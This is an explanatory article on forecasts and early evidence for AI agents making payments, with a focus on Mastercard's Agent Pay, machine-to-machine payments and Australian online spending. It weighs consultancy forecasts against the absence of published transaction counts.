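AI can influence a large amount of spending even if agents make no payments. If a person asks ChatGPT which film to see and then buys two tickets on the cinema's website for A$48, AI has influenced the purchase, but the person has made the payment. If an agent had bought the tickets, the A$48 would also count as an agent payment. A forecast of AI-influenced spending is therefore little help to a bank or shop estimating how many agent payments to prepare for.

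Some forecasts distinguish between agents helping people shop and agents buying for them. *Agentic Commerce*, from the consulting firm BCG, estimates that agents could assist with 55 per cent of online spending but that autonomous agents could drive only 18 per cent. The consultancy EDC expects agents to complete the purchase in 29 per cent of the world's consumer e-commerce by 2030, according to The Paypers' *The shift to agentic commerce and its impact on the next decade*. A later Mastercard forecast, covered in The Paypers' *Mastercard one in ten shoppers to use AI by 2030*, appears more modest. It must refer to buying through agents, since more than one in ten shoppers already use AI to search.

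Both percentages are shares of online shopping, which is a small part of all spending. Australians spent a record A$82.6 billion online in 2025, according to Australia Post figures in Post & Parcel's *Australia Post*. Mastercard's A$670 billion is about eight times that. Australia Post expects agentic AI to influence 30 per cent of digital commerce transactions by 2030. Thirty per cent of 2025's online spending would be about A$25 billion, and agents would pay for only part of it.

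### Personal agents and payments between machines

The strongest claim that ordinary use has begun dates from October 2026. In the Fortune article *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) reports that mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had suddenly become popular. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, called this "a bit of a turning point". He said that a year earlier the industry had expected agent shopping to depend on protocols that take some technical skill to use. People can use personal agents without knowing anything about protocols.

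According to Roberts, Agent Pay lets agents like Muse pay retailers and settle government bills such as parking fines. This removes an obstacle that remained after the Australian trial in January, when the public could not use Matilda. If Muse or Dots can use Agent Pay in Australia, a CBA or Westpac customer may need only an enabled card and a shop that accepts these payments. Neither bank appears to have announced support for Muse or Dots.

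Lambert is more cautious than the headline, predicting that "we're rapidly getting to something that will see real adoption." Lambert's employer earns fees from the payments. Roberts describes a critical mass of eager consumers but gives no figures for shoppers or card payments.

Mastercard has also extended agent payments beyond consumers. Agent Pay for Machines, which it launched in June, lets AI agents transact with each other, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports. In October Mastercard published a demonstration titled *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). A video that Roberts describes shows how this might work. The owner of a granola bar business gives an agent US$400 to run a social media campaign, and the agent spends it on advertising, images, music and a script, making many small purchases that the owner never sees individually.

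The tool uses x402, the protocol for paying for web resources. Processing costs have usually ruled out very small payments, such as 50 or 75 cents for a piece of data, but Roberts expects it to make them practical. The service has launched, but the granola campaign is a demonstration and gives little indication of whether Australians will let an agent book their holidays.

Payments between machines also make agent payments harder to count. One advertising campaign could produce dozens of transactions, while a family's weekly grocery order produces one. Roberts illustrates the scale of agents' shopping by linking to a Fortune story about payments on Base, a blockchain whose public records let outsiders count transactions. Many transactions on Base would not mean many people had let an agent use their bank card.

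The market research firm Juniper Research estimates the value of agentic transactions at US$8 billion in 2026 and forecasts US$1.5 trillion in 2030, according to TechNode Global. The total would have to multiply by about 3.7 each year to reach that level. Juniper describes the deployments of 2025 and 2026 as early pilots, and it expects agents to add to ordinary online checkouts in the near term, not replace them.

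Mastercard could provide a better figure because it tags every Agent Pay transaction. It should know how many there have been, in which countries, and how many cardholders made a second purchase, but it does not appear to have published any of these numbers by December 2026. Even a full count would leave out purchases that agents make with a card saved at a shop, because Mastercard cannot tell these apart from purchases the cardholder makes.
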